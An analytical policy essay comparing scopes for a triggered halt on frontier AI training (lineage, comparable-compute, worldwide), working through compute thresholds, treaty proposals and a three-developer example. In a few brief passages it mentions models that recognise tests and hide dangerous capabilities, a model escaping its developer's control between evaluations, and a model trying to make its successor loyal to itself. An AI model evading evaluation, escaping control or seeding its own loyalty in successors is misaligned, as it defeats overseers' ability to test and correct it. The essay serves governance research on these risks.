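# Who should stop when one AI model crosses a danger threshold: its developer, all runs of similar scale, or everyone

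## What a triggered halt is and whom it can bind

A triggered halt is a rule that requires developers to stop training advanced artificial intelligence once a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability specified in advance. The rule needs a trigger, the capability level at which the halt begins, and a scope, the set of developers who must stop. Proposals differ in scope. Some would stop only the developer whose model reached the trigger, others every training run of similar size, and others every leading developer in the world.

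### Frontier models and the computing power behind them

Frontier models are roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, but there is no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing ones, based on risk, computing power or capability relative to other models, along with the view that the term is hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any model no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of benchmarks. The choice of definition affects whom a halt binds. A halt on "all frontier developers" would cover a company eight months behind the leader under the one-year definition, but might not under the Seoul wording.

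A model consists of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work through data and adjust the weights until the model does well at the tasks its developer has chosen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stresses that no engineer writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Developers therefore find out what a model can do by testing it during or after the run.

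The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators already use compute as a rough proxy for capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

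The proxy works, as far as it does, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) treats compute as an initial filter, to be followed by closer inspection. It also reports the objection that scaling laws are only patterns observed so far, with no guarantee that they will continue. Early rules also focused mainly on pre-training, the long first phase of a run. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that two other uses of compute have since become relatively more important: reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and the extra computing a finished model does before it answers. Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

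### From a test result to an order to stop

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping someone acquire a weapon, or copying itself to other machines. The trigger for a halt is a level of performance on these tests, fixed in advance.

Choosing that level is hard. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may also be harmless. A model can answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur build a bioweapon, so a trigger tied to a quiz would halt a lot of harmless work. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade policymakers and the public to accept something as drastic as a pause, such as a hypothetical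 randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

Tests can also miss a model's capabilities. Rewording a prompt can shift a score significantly, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A model that reaches the trigger therefore causes a halt only if somebody discovers that it has.

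Policy writers call a rule of this form an if-then commitment. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk-management measures in the industry remain voluntary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a capability threshold gets stronger security and stricter release controls. A triggered halt is a more severe response to the same kind of finding.

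Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that uses a compute threshold to select training runs for review. AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies, examine each of those models at intervals during training. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states that signed must make sure its development pauses. Taken literally, that clause stops only that one model, however many countries sign, so the membership of an agreement and the scope of its halt are separate choices.

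Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* lists what a credible pause has to specify: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The list should also include whom the pause binds.

### Moratoriums and compute caps

An unconditional moratorium applies from a set date, whether or not tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A 2023 open letter asked all AI laboratories for such a moratorium, a six-month pause in training, but none paused, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would go further and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), even if nobody had found a dangerous model.

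A fixed compute cap limits training runs by the FLOP they use. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, so their cap would forbid a new run of that size even if the resulting model were harmless.

Inspectors can check a compute cap by counting chips and operations, without having to trust a test. But a cap becomes outdated as algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability developers get from a given amount of compute, keeps rising. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. A triggered halt leaves developers alone until someone finds that a model has crossed the danger threshold, so it is much less burdensome than a cap as long as nobody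 does. Its weakness is that when the threshold is crossed, the dangerous model already exists and its weights are on someone's servers.

### Three developers and three scopes

An invented example illustrates the choice of scope. Developer A crosses the trigger with a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. Developer B, in the same country, has a run of 4×10^26 FLOP and is three months behind A, meaning that B is now where A was three months ago. Developer C, in another country, has a run of 1×10^26 FLOP and is six months behind A. The halt lasts six months and stops only training. Whether A may keep selling access to its existing models is a separate decision.

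The numbers are made up but plausible. C's run is right at the old US reporting line, and A's is five times as large. C's lag matches a late 2025 estimate by Scher and colleagues that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. The cap Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit all three runs.

A **lineage halt** binds only the developer or lineage that crossed the trigger. A lineage is a model together with the models derived from its weights, outputs or training recipe. In the example, A stops while B and C continue. If B had trained its model on the outputs of A's model, a practice known as distillation, B's model would belong to the lineage and B would have to stop too. Neither B nor C has done this.

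A **comparable-scale halt** binds every training run near or above the compute of the run that crossed the threshold, so someone has to decide what counts as near. Suppose the line is half of A's compute, or 2.5×10^26 FLOP. B's run is above it and stops, while C's is well below it and continues. C could not start a run above the line during the six months, though, assuming the halt had legal force in C's country. If the line were a fifth of A's compute, C's current run would have to stop too. The test triggers this halt, but compute determines which runs it binds, so it has the weaknesses of both measures.

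A **worldwide halt** binds all frontier developers in all countries, whatever their own models can do. A, B and C all stop, even though no test has found anything wrong with C's model and C's run used a fifth of the compute. Actual plans approach this ideal to varying degrees. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, starts from an agreement among the NATO members and China that some less capable states might not join.

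| Developer | Training run | Position | Lineage halt | Comparable-scale halt | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 FLOP | Crossed the trigger | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| B | 4×10^26 FLOP | Same country, three months behind | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| C | 1×10^26 FLOP | Another country, six months behind | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The more companies a halt covers, the harder it is to find anyone with the authority to order it. A's own managers could stop A tomorrow. To stop B as well, A could seek an agreement with it, but Felstead warns that US courts might treat such a pact as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output, which is illegal under antitrust law whatever the justification. The features that would make the pact work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating) would also prove that an agreement existed. A statute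 ordering both companies to stop would largely remove this problem. Neither a statute in A's country nor a contract between A and B can bind C, whose own government would have to agree.

### Where the designs part

Whether B should stop depends first on what A's crossing shows about B's model. B used 80 per cent of A's compute, so if capability follows compute closely, B's model is probably at or near the trigger, and letting the run continue would make little sense. If A crossed because of its own training method, B's model may be far from the trigger. Compute can also be a poor guide to the danger of small runs. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) identifies training a small but dangerously capable model, below the FLOP line, as the main way to game a compute threshold. C's run might be an example, and a halt on runs of comparable scale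 would not cover it.

If A halts while B and C keep their old pace, B reaches A's position after three months and C after six. B would presumably cross the trigger then too, and a lineage halt that applied to each developer in turn would stop it, provided somebody tested B's model. C may not be subject to such a rule. Anthropic makes the general point that a pause by a single laboratory would mostly change who the front-runner is. These estimates assume that a follower needs as many months to reach a stopped leader as separate the two developers today, but it could need more or fewer.

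*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the few companies capable of frontier training do one or two runs a year, so a six-month halt could set a developer back by as much as a whole run. Under a lineage halt, only A would bear that loss. Under a comparable-scale halt, B would bear it too, even though testers found the danger in someone else's model. A worldwide halt would also affect C, which was furthest from the danger to begin with.

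Developers that would have to stop also have reasons to hide things. Scholefield and colleagues note that developers face a conflict of interest when they design and run tests that might expose risks in their own products. A lineage halt makes this conflict worse because an honest report from A would give B the lead, which gives A a reason not to test as hard as it could. A worldwide halt removes B's chance to profit, but it means that B and C also benefit if A stays silent, and once the halt begins, everyone has a reason to cheat. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever keeps training while the others pause could take the lead.

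### Proposals in place of law

No law or treaty known as of late November 2026 imposes a worldwide halt of this kind. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He wanted the framework within a year and with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

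The closest thing to a trigger in recent diplomacy is a joint statement from September 2026, in which 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. This is far from a halt. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement binds nobody and names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In June 2026, Felstead treated a US statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds as a hypothetical, with nothing to suggest that one was imminent. The agreement that technology executives signed in September, when President Trump brought them together, is mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

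Much of the debate therefore rests on treaty proposals, models of how developers would behave, and partial cases, such as OpenAI and Anthropic pausing parts of their own work in 2026. At least once, a government has done something close to a triggered halt. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay from June 2026, recounts that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company then disabled both. The order applied to a single developer, as a lineage halt would, but it restricted the use of finished models and did not stop a training run.

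## The case for halting only the developer that crossed

The argument for a lineage halt grew out of a debate about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), an early kind of if-then commitment in which a company promises to stop building more powerful models once tests find certain capabilities. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, evhub (2023) welcomed the campaigns for a general pause but thought they lacked a coherent policy, and offered RSPs as a better one. He disclosed that he was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

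### Every developer stops at the same point

In an online exchange about such policies, another writer asked evhub whether a government enforcing them could order a national pause if a test found a dangerous capability. evhub answered that presumably only the company with the dangerous model would have to stop, and that others still in compliance could carry on. He wanted the state to have the power to order such stops, and saw the companies' voluntary policies as a step towards a law.

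In the earlier example of three developers, A crosses the trigger first and must stop. It can resume only if it demonstrates that it can go further safely, for instance by showing that it understands its model well enough. If it cannot, it stays stopped while B and then C reach the trigger, and each of them must also stop unless it can demonstrate what A could not. If neither can, A has lost its lead, but nobody has gone past the trigger. If A can demonstrate that it is safe to continue, it carries on, still ahead of B and C, until it reaches a higher trigger and has to prove more.

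A halt of this kind has no fixed length. If A could restart after six months regardless of what it had learned about its model, the trigger would only delay the danger. Because the halt ends with a demonstration, it also rewards safety research, since a developer that has done the work early keeps its lead instead of waiting while the others catch up.

A developer enters the halt because of a capability evaluation and leaves it by passing a safety evaluation. *RSPs are pauses done right* defines the first as a test of what a model could do if it tried, such as copying itself to other machines, and the second as a test of the circumstances in which it would actually try. evhub thought that engineers could make capability evaluations reliable with careful work and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can bring out skills a model does not show when simply asked. That looks more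 doubtful now that models more often recognise when they are being tested. Proving that a model is safe is even harder, so A might be stuck for a long time. Supporters of the lineage halt accept this because B and C would be stuck at the same point.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar tiered rule on 30 November 2026. A company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of one tier of capability before moving to the next, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not explain what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

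### What has to be true of the tests and the trigger

The argument fails if B or C can go past the point where A stopped, so the same trigger has to apply to every follower. That requires a common measure, which the industry does not yet have. OpenAI proposes to track capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

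It also requires someone to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a model is released. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. That may be manageable, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. But a test before release comes too late to halt training, because B could train a model well past the trigger and use it internally for months before releasing anything.

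Even a uniform rule may not bind everyone equally. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too. If developer A reports honestly and developer B games its report, A must halt while B overtakes it. A developer in another country might face no test at all.

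The trigger must also lie below the level of real danger. evhub attached this condition to the claim that nothing terrible happens when everyone is blocked at the same spot. By the end of the story, A, B and C each have a model at the trigger, so there are three sets of weights to guard and three companies that might misuse or lose control of their model. If evaluators test a run once a month, a model could be below the trigger at one test and far above it at the next. The gap between the trigger and real danger therefore has to be larger than the largest jump a model could make between tests, and nobody knows how large that is.

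A threshold that is safe enough with one developer at it may not be safe enough with three. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes an ideal regime that limits the risk each company may run, as judged by outside assessors. It uses 1 per cent existential risk per company per month as an illustration. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^(3×17), or about 40 per cent.

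### Cyberattack, autonomy and AI research

The writer who had questioned evhub accepted a lineage halt for some capabilities. If one company's system became very good at cyberattacks, for example, that company could stop while the others continued. The writer was less sure about systems that showed signs of copying themselves, deceiving people or seeking power, or that could develop better AI systems, and asked whether stopping one company would be enough if three to ten others were within a few months of the same point. That gap is realistic, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

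evhub replied with the argument that everyone ends up blocked at the same point. He made no exception for autonomy or AI research, so the reply is only as good as the assumption that the trigger lies well below the danger, and that assumption is safer for some capabilities than for others.

Much of the harm from a model that can carry out cyberattacks depends on who gets to use it. A can restrict access to its model, and B's weaker one adds less to what attackers can already do. A few months' notice also gives defenders time to fix their software. The harm from a model that can act autonomously could begin inside the company, before anyone outside has access. If B's model becomes able to escape B's control between two tests, ordering B to stop after the second may be too late.

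AI research is an even harder case, because the capability being tested also speeds up progress toward the trigger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If B speeds up in the same way, it will reach the trigger sooner than its current distance from A suggests. Its model will also improve more between tests, so a gap between trigger and danger that is wide enough today could be too narrow next year.

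A halt on training also leaves A free to use the model that crossed. A's staff could spend the halt having it write code and design experiments for its successor, then resume training with a better plan. For this capability, the questioner's doubt seems right unless the halt also covers internal use and B and C are tested frequently while A is stopped. If both conditions are met, evhub's reply is much more convincing.

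### Evidence, speed and legal simplicity

Three further arguments for the narrow halt do not depend on everyone being blocked at the same point.

One argument is that a halt should be proportionate. When A crosses, the test is evidence about A's model, and nobody has yet found anything wrong with B's or C's. Proportion matters more because such tests can produce false alarms. Under a lineage halt, a false alarm delays one company by some months, while under a worldwide halt it delays every frontier developer by the same amount. Amodei takes a similar view of legal liability. In a passage Zvi quotes, he wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault.

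A narrow order can also fit the problem better. The AI Futures Project imagines a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. The best response would be to take that model out of use and wait for good safeguards, though slowing everything down would probably help too. An order to one developer can require that response, while a limit on computing power cannot.

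The second argument is speed. Officials can halt A with a finding about one model and an order to one company. They do not have to decide what counts as comparable compute, search for every run above that level or wait for another government to agree. If A's model is dangerous, the weeks saved could matter more than covering other developers.

The law is simpler too. A can stop without an agreement with B, which avoids the antitrust problem that Felstead describes, and a regulator that already licenses or inspects A does not need a treaty to order it to stop. But a power aimed at single companies is easier to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown based on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes, and that rules based on judgements of risk are more vulnerable to a malicious government. The capability test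 that starts a lineage halt can be fairly objective, but the decision to let A resume is a judgement about safety, which an official could delay for political reasons or rush to help a friend.

### The power to block a single model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei tried to limit this danger by proposing that government be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside tests found to pose unacceptable risks. The power would cover only cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but did not say what it would consist of. He based the proposal on aircraft regulation, in which an agency tests each product and can block or reverse its release.

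His essay of 30 November 2026 extends the idea from release to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it "an early outline" of legislation and bases it on five principles. UA.News gives the fullest account of them:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release, and would publicly report serious incidents.
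- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with the access of an employee, rather as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
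- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. The agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would either limit the computing power that companies spend on expanding capabilities, or block the training and deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers the block, with an agency setting the levels.

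A limit on computing power would bind every company it covered, whether or not that company's models were dangerous. The block that Amodei prefers would apply only to models that had reached a given level. It would end once safety and security improved, so it is close to a legal version of evhub's scheme. It would also help give every American developer the same trigger, which voluntary policies cannot guarantee. Amodei is not proposing a general halt, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

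An American law would not bind C, so Amodei proposes holding China back by other means. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists these as blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and secret methods, and acting more firmly against distillation. These measures might delay C from reaching the trigger, but they would not stop C once it got there.

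The agency would have to set the capability levels and decide how much extra safety is enough to match a given gain in capability. It would also have to decide what happens to the rest of the company, such as whether A could start another run the next day with the same staff, data and methods if the agency blocked the training of one model.

### Where a lineage ends

The answer depends on whether the halt applies to the model, its lineage or the whole developer. A halt on the model stops only the run that produced it. A halt on the lineage also stops the models derived from it, whoever owns them. A halt on the developer stops all frontier training at A and does not affect anyone else. The table shows how each one, read literally, would work in some difficult cases.

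| Case | Halt on the model | Halt on the lineage | Halt on the whole developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tunes a copy of the model | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| A starts a successor from new weights, using the same recipe | Continues | Stops, if inspectors can prove the link | Stops |
| B distils A's model | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| A thief trains the stolen weights further | Continues | Stops on paper | Continues |
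| A's former staff repeat the recipe at a new company | Continues | Stops, if inspectors can prove the link | Continues |
| A buys a company that has an unrelated model | Continues | Continues | Stops |

A halt on the model alone is too easy to evade. The developer can copy the weights, rename the copy and train that instead. If inspectors catch this, the developer can start again from random weights and repeat what worked. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty clause that would pause development of the unacceptable model, but the clause has this weakness unless the treaty also defines what counts as the same model.

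A halt on the lineage closes that gap, and it is easiest to enforce on weights. A fine-tuned copy begins with the same numbers as the original, so an inspector with access to both can usually see the resemblance. Finding the copies is harder. If A had already published the weights, thousands of people might have them. A thief would violate the halt from the first day of training, but an order does little against someone the authorities cannot find or reach. Protecting the weights before the crossing therefore does more good than outlawing copies afterwards. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder.

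The rule would have to say how much distillation places a model in the lineage. If B trains mainly on millions of answers that it collected from A's model, B's model clearly belongs. But A's customers also publish text that the model wrote, and B's next training set will contain some of it whether B wants it or not. Taken literally, a rule covering every model trained on A's outputs could soon cover almost the whole industry, so it would need to require deliberate collection or a minimum share of the training data. It would also have to address cases where B distilled an older model of A's that never reached the trigger, because it is hard to say why B should stop then.

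The definition is weakest on the training recipe. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how followers benefit from a leader without using its weights. They adopt efficiency gains the leader has proven, train on the same specialised datasets or practice environments, read its researchers' blog posts and pick up ideas at parties. If all of this counts as descent, B and C probably both belong to A's lineage and the narrow halt becomes a broad one, but if none of it counts, A can start its successor the next day. There is no obvious place to draw a line between these extremes, and enforcing any line would require inspectors to compare rival companies' trade secrets.

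The same difficulty arises when the crossed model helps with research. Suppose it designed the experiments behind a new training method, and A then used the method on fresh weights. The new model contains none of the old weights and may never have trained on the crossed model's outputs, yet it depends heavily on that model's work. Amodei's waiting period would delay such a model without settling whether it counts as a descendant of the crossed one.

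Halting the whole developer avoids most of these disputes within A, since inspectors need to know only that A is training a frontier model, not where the model came from. The halt covers a successor, a fine-tuned copy and a new run by the same staff, but it doesn't apply to anyone outside A. Staff can resign and start again under another name, and B can go on training the model it distilled. The halt can also stop harmless work. If A buys a company whose model has no connection with its own, the purchase alone would halt that company's training. Leaving the company free would let A move its frontier work there, so the rule could exempt it only as long as it received no staff, methods or chips from A.

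The most workable version probably combines two of these. It would stop frontier training at A and at any company A controls. It would also stop anyone else who trains a copy of the model that crossed or deliberately distils it. It would not cover general methods, because no inspector could trace them reliably, so a rival that had learned A's recipe by reading or hiring could keep training until its own model failed a test.

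## The case for halting all training at comparable compute

Halting all training at comparable compute would stop a rival that had learned A's recipe by reading about it or hiring people who knew it. Inspectors would only need to know how much compute the rival's run was going to use, and would not have to prove where the recipe came from.

### Stopping a run before it crosses

Testers cannot examine a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained, but officials can estimate a run's compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip built for AI. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed, which means each H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At that rate, the cluster would reach 2.5×10^26 FLOP after about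 29 days and 5×10^26 after about 58.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody has thought to test for. With a limit on the number of operations, a regulator can stop a large run without knowing what those dangers are.

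The timing matters because a trained model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run it afterwards. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saved versions from earlier in the run, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. A comparable-scale halt tries to stop B before it has dangerous weights of its own, while a lineage halt would stop it only afterwards.

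Halting all training at comparable compute also treats A and B alike, so a government could not easily use the rule to punish one of them, as the AI Futures Project pointed out. And B cannot use A's halt to take the lead.

### From the 2023 open letter to the MIRI agreement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the idea of halting training above a certain size prominent. It called for a six-month pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast they increased their compute.

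The letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, since most researchers agreed that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power. The pause would affect only the few companies able to train at that scale, and they could keep selling the models they already had.

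Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed specific compute limits. The draft treaty would ban developing, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Governments would also rehearse stopping a run just before or just after it passed the upper limit.

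Scher and colleagues kept the upper figure in the agreement they drafted in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The developer of a monitored run (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP) must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

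The agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when it took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10^24 FLOP threshold, many with published weights. Governments could not stop people from using the published models, but they could stop anyone from making large changes to them.

The agreement comes closest to a triggered halt in its rules for monitored runs. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agreement's technical agency can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe to continue. The agency could stop B's run because of what inspectors had found in A's, although the United States or China could veto the order. The agreement does not define "class". If it means every run above a certain size, the order would be a comparable-scale halt, but it could also mean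 every run that used a particular training method.

Miotti's two thresholds and the three in the MIRI agreement are fixed caps that officials can revise. They do not depend on a test, and neither did the six-month pause in the open letter, though an international agency could lift Miotti's ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Only the power to pause a class of runs lets officials extend a halt from one model to others because of a finding about capabilities.

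In the MIRI agreement, that power applies mostly to training runs below the cap, which already rules out the runs of A, B and C. A comparable-scale halt would apply the same power to runs at the frontier, with no permanent cap above them.

### Deriving a line from a crossing

Once A's model has crossed the trigger, regulators start from the compute used in A's run, 5×10^26 FLOP, and decide how far below it to set the limit. The margin depends on how much more efficient they think a rival's methods could be. A developer that gets twice as much capability from each operation could match A's model with half the compute, so a limit at half of A's compute protects against rivals up to twice as efficient as A.

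*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) studies thresholds that move with the frontier, set 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model so far, which means dividing that model's compute by about 3, 10 or 32. These thresholds were meant for deciding which models should face extra reporting requirements, but regulators could use the same margins for a halt. Starting from A's run, the cutoffs would be about 1.6×10^26, 5×10^25 and 1.6×10^25 FLOP. B would have to stop under any of them, while C, at 10^26 FLOP, could continue only under the highest.

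The regulators must also decide which operations to count. Suppose that A used 3×10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 2×10^26 for reinforcement learning. If only pre-training counted, half of A's compute would be 1.5×10^26, and B could keep its pre-training just under that figure while using unlimited compute for reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting every process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

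Their definition is less clear about text that a model generates for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeeded. A developer can also have an existing model write millions of worked solutions and train a new model on them. Generating the attempts or solutions takes a lot of compute but changes no weights, so a literal reading might leave it out. A regulator could include it by counting all the operations that a developer spends on generating material for a run.

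Distillation is harder to handle by counting compute. A company might distil A's model with only 10^25 FLOP and stay far below the compute limit. Adding the 5×10^26 FLOP that went into A's model would put the company over the limit, but the same rule would catch every small model that had learned from a large one, however limited its abilities. It makes more sense to borrow from the lineage halt and forbid anyone to distil the model that crossed the danger threshold, whatever the size of the run.

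Two smaller rules would prevent evasion. First, the limit should apply to all the compute used to train a given set of weights, because B could otherwise split its run of 4×10^26 FLOP into two runs of 2×10^26, with the second continuing from the first. Second, further training of existing models needs a lower limit, or B could keep improving last year's model and call it fine-tuning. The MIRI agreement sets that limit at a tenth of the main one, which here would be 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

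Regulators must count A's compute and everyone else's the same way. Miotti's treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. Another developer could gain a good deal if regulators counted its run differently from the one that crossed the threshold.

### How fast the line ages

A line at 2.5×10^26 FLOP stops B's run but not C's, and C's next run can use two and a half times as much compute as its current one. A and B can also start new runs below the line, unless a separate order stops A. None of these runs should reach the trigger at first, if capability follows compute and nobody's methods are much better than A's were.

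As methods improve, however, a developer will eventually be able to match A's capability with compute below the line. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, and A's run used m times as much compute as the line allows, this takes 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months. With the line at half of A's compute, m is 2, and the wait is about 7.6 months if efficiency triples each year or 4.6 months if it grows sixfold. The table also includes 60-fold annual growth, the top of the range Barnett cites.

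| Line, as a share of A's compute | Efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (2.5×10^26 FLOP) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.0 months |
| One fifth (10^26 FLOP) | 17.6 months | 10.8 months | 4.7 months |
| One tenth (5×10^25 FLOP) | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 6.7 months |

A line at half of A's compute would last through a six-month halt without revision only at the slowest of these rates. Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that everyone starts with A's methods. If B already gets one and a half times as much from its compute as A did, B could match A under the line after about 3.1 months instead of 7.6.

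Regulators cannot wait until the end of these periods to lower the line, because they would have no margin left by then. To ensure that A's capability always requires at least one and a half times the compute the line allows, they would have to cut the line by a quarter about every three months if efficiency triples each year, and about every two months if it grows sixfold. At the faster rate, the third cut would come after roughly six months and lower the line to about 1.05×10^26 FLOP, barely above C's current run. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, a cut would be due in less than four weeks.

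So on the moderate assumptions, the line has to be lowered every two or three months, about as often as some of the researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues recommend. The yearly review in Miotti's treaty would be too slow for a line set at half. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical agency change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. It might be simpler to write the schedule into the original order, so that the line falls each month by 9 per cent (for threefold yearly growth) or 14 per cent (for sixfold) unless officials decide otherwise.

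If the line falls over time and a run has to comply only with the line on its first day, developers will rush to start runs just before each cut. On 100,000 H100s, a run at the original line lasts 29 days, so this would delay the effect of a cut by about a month. On 10,000 chips, the run would last nearly ten months, and exempting it would defeat the purpose of the cut. The safer rule is to apply the line in force on the day a run ends, and to publish the schedule of cuts in advance so that developers can plan.

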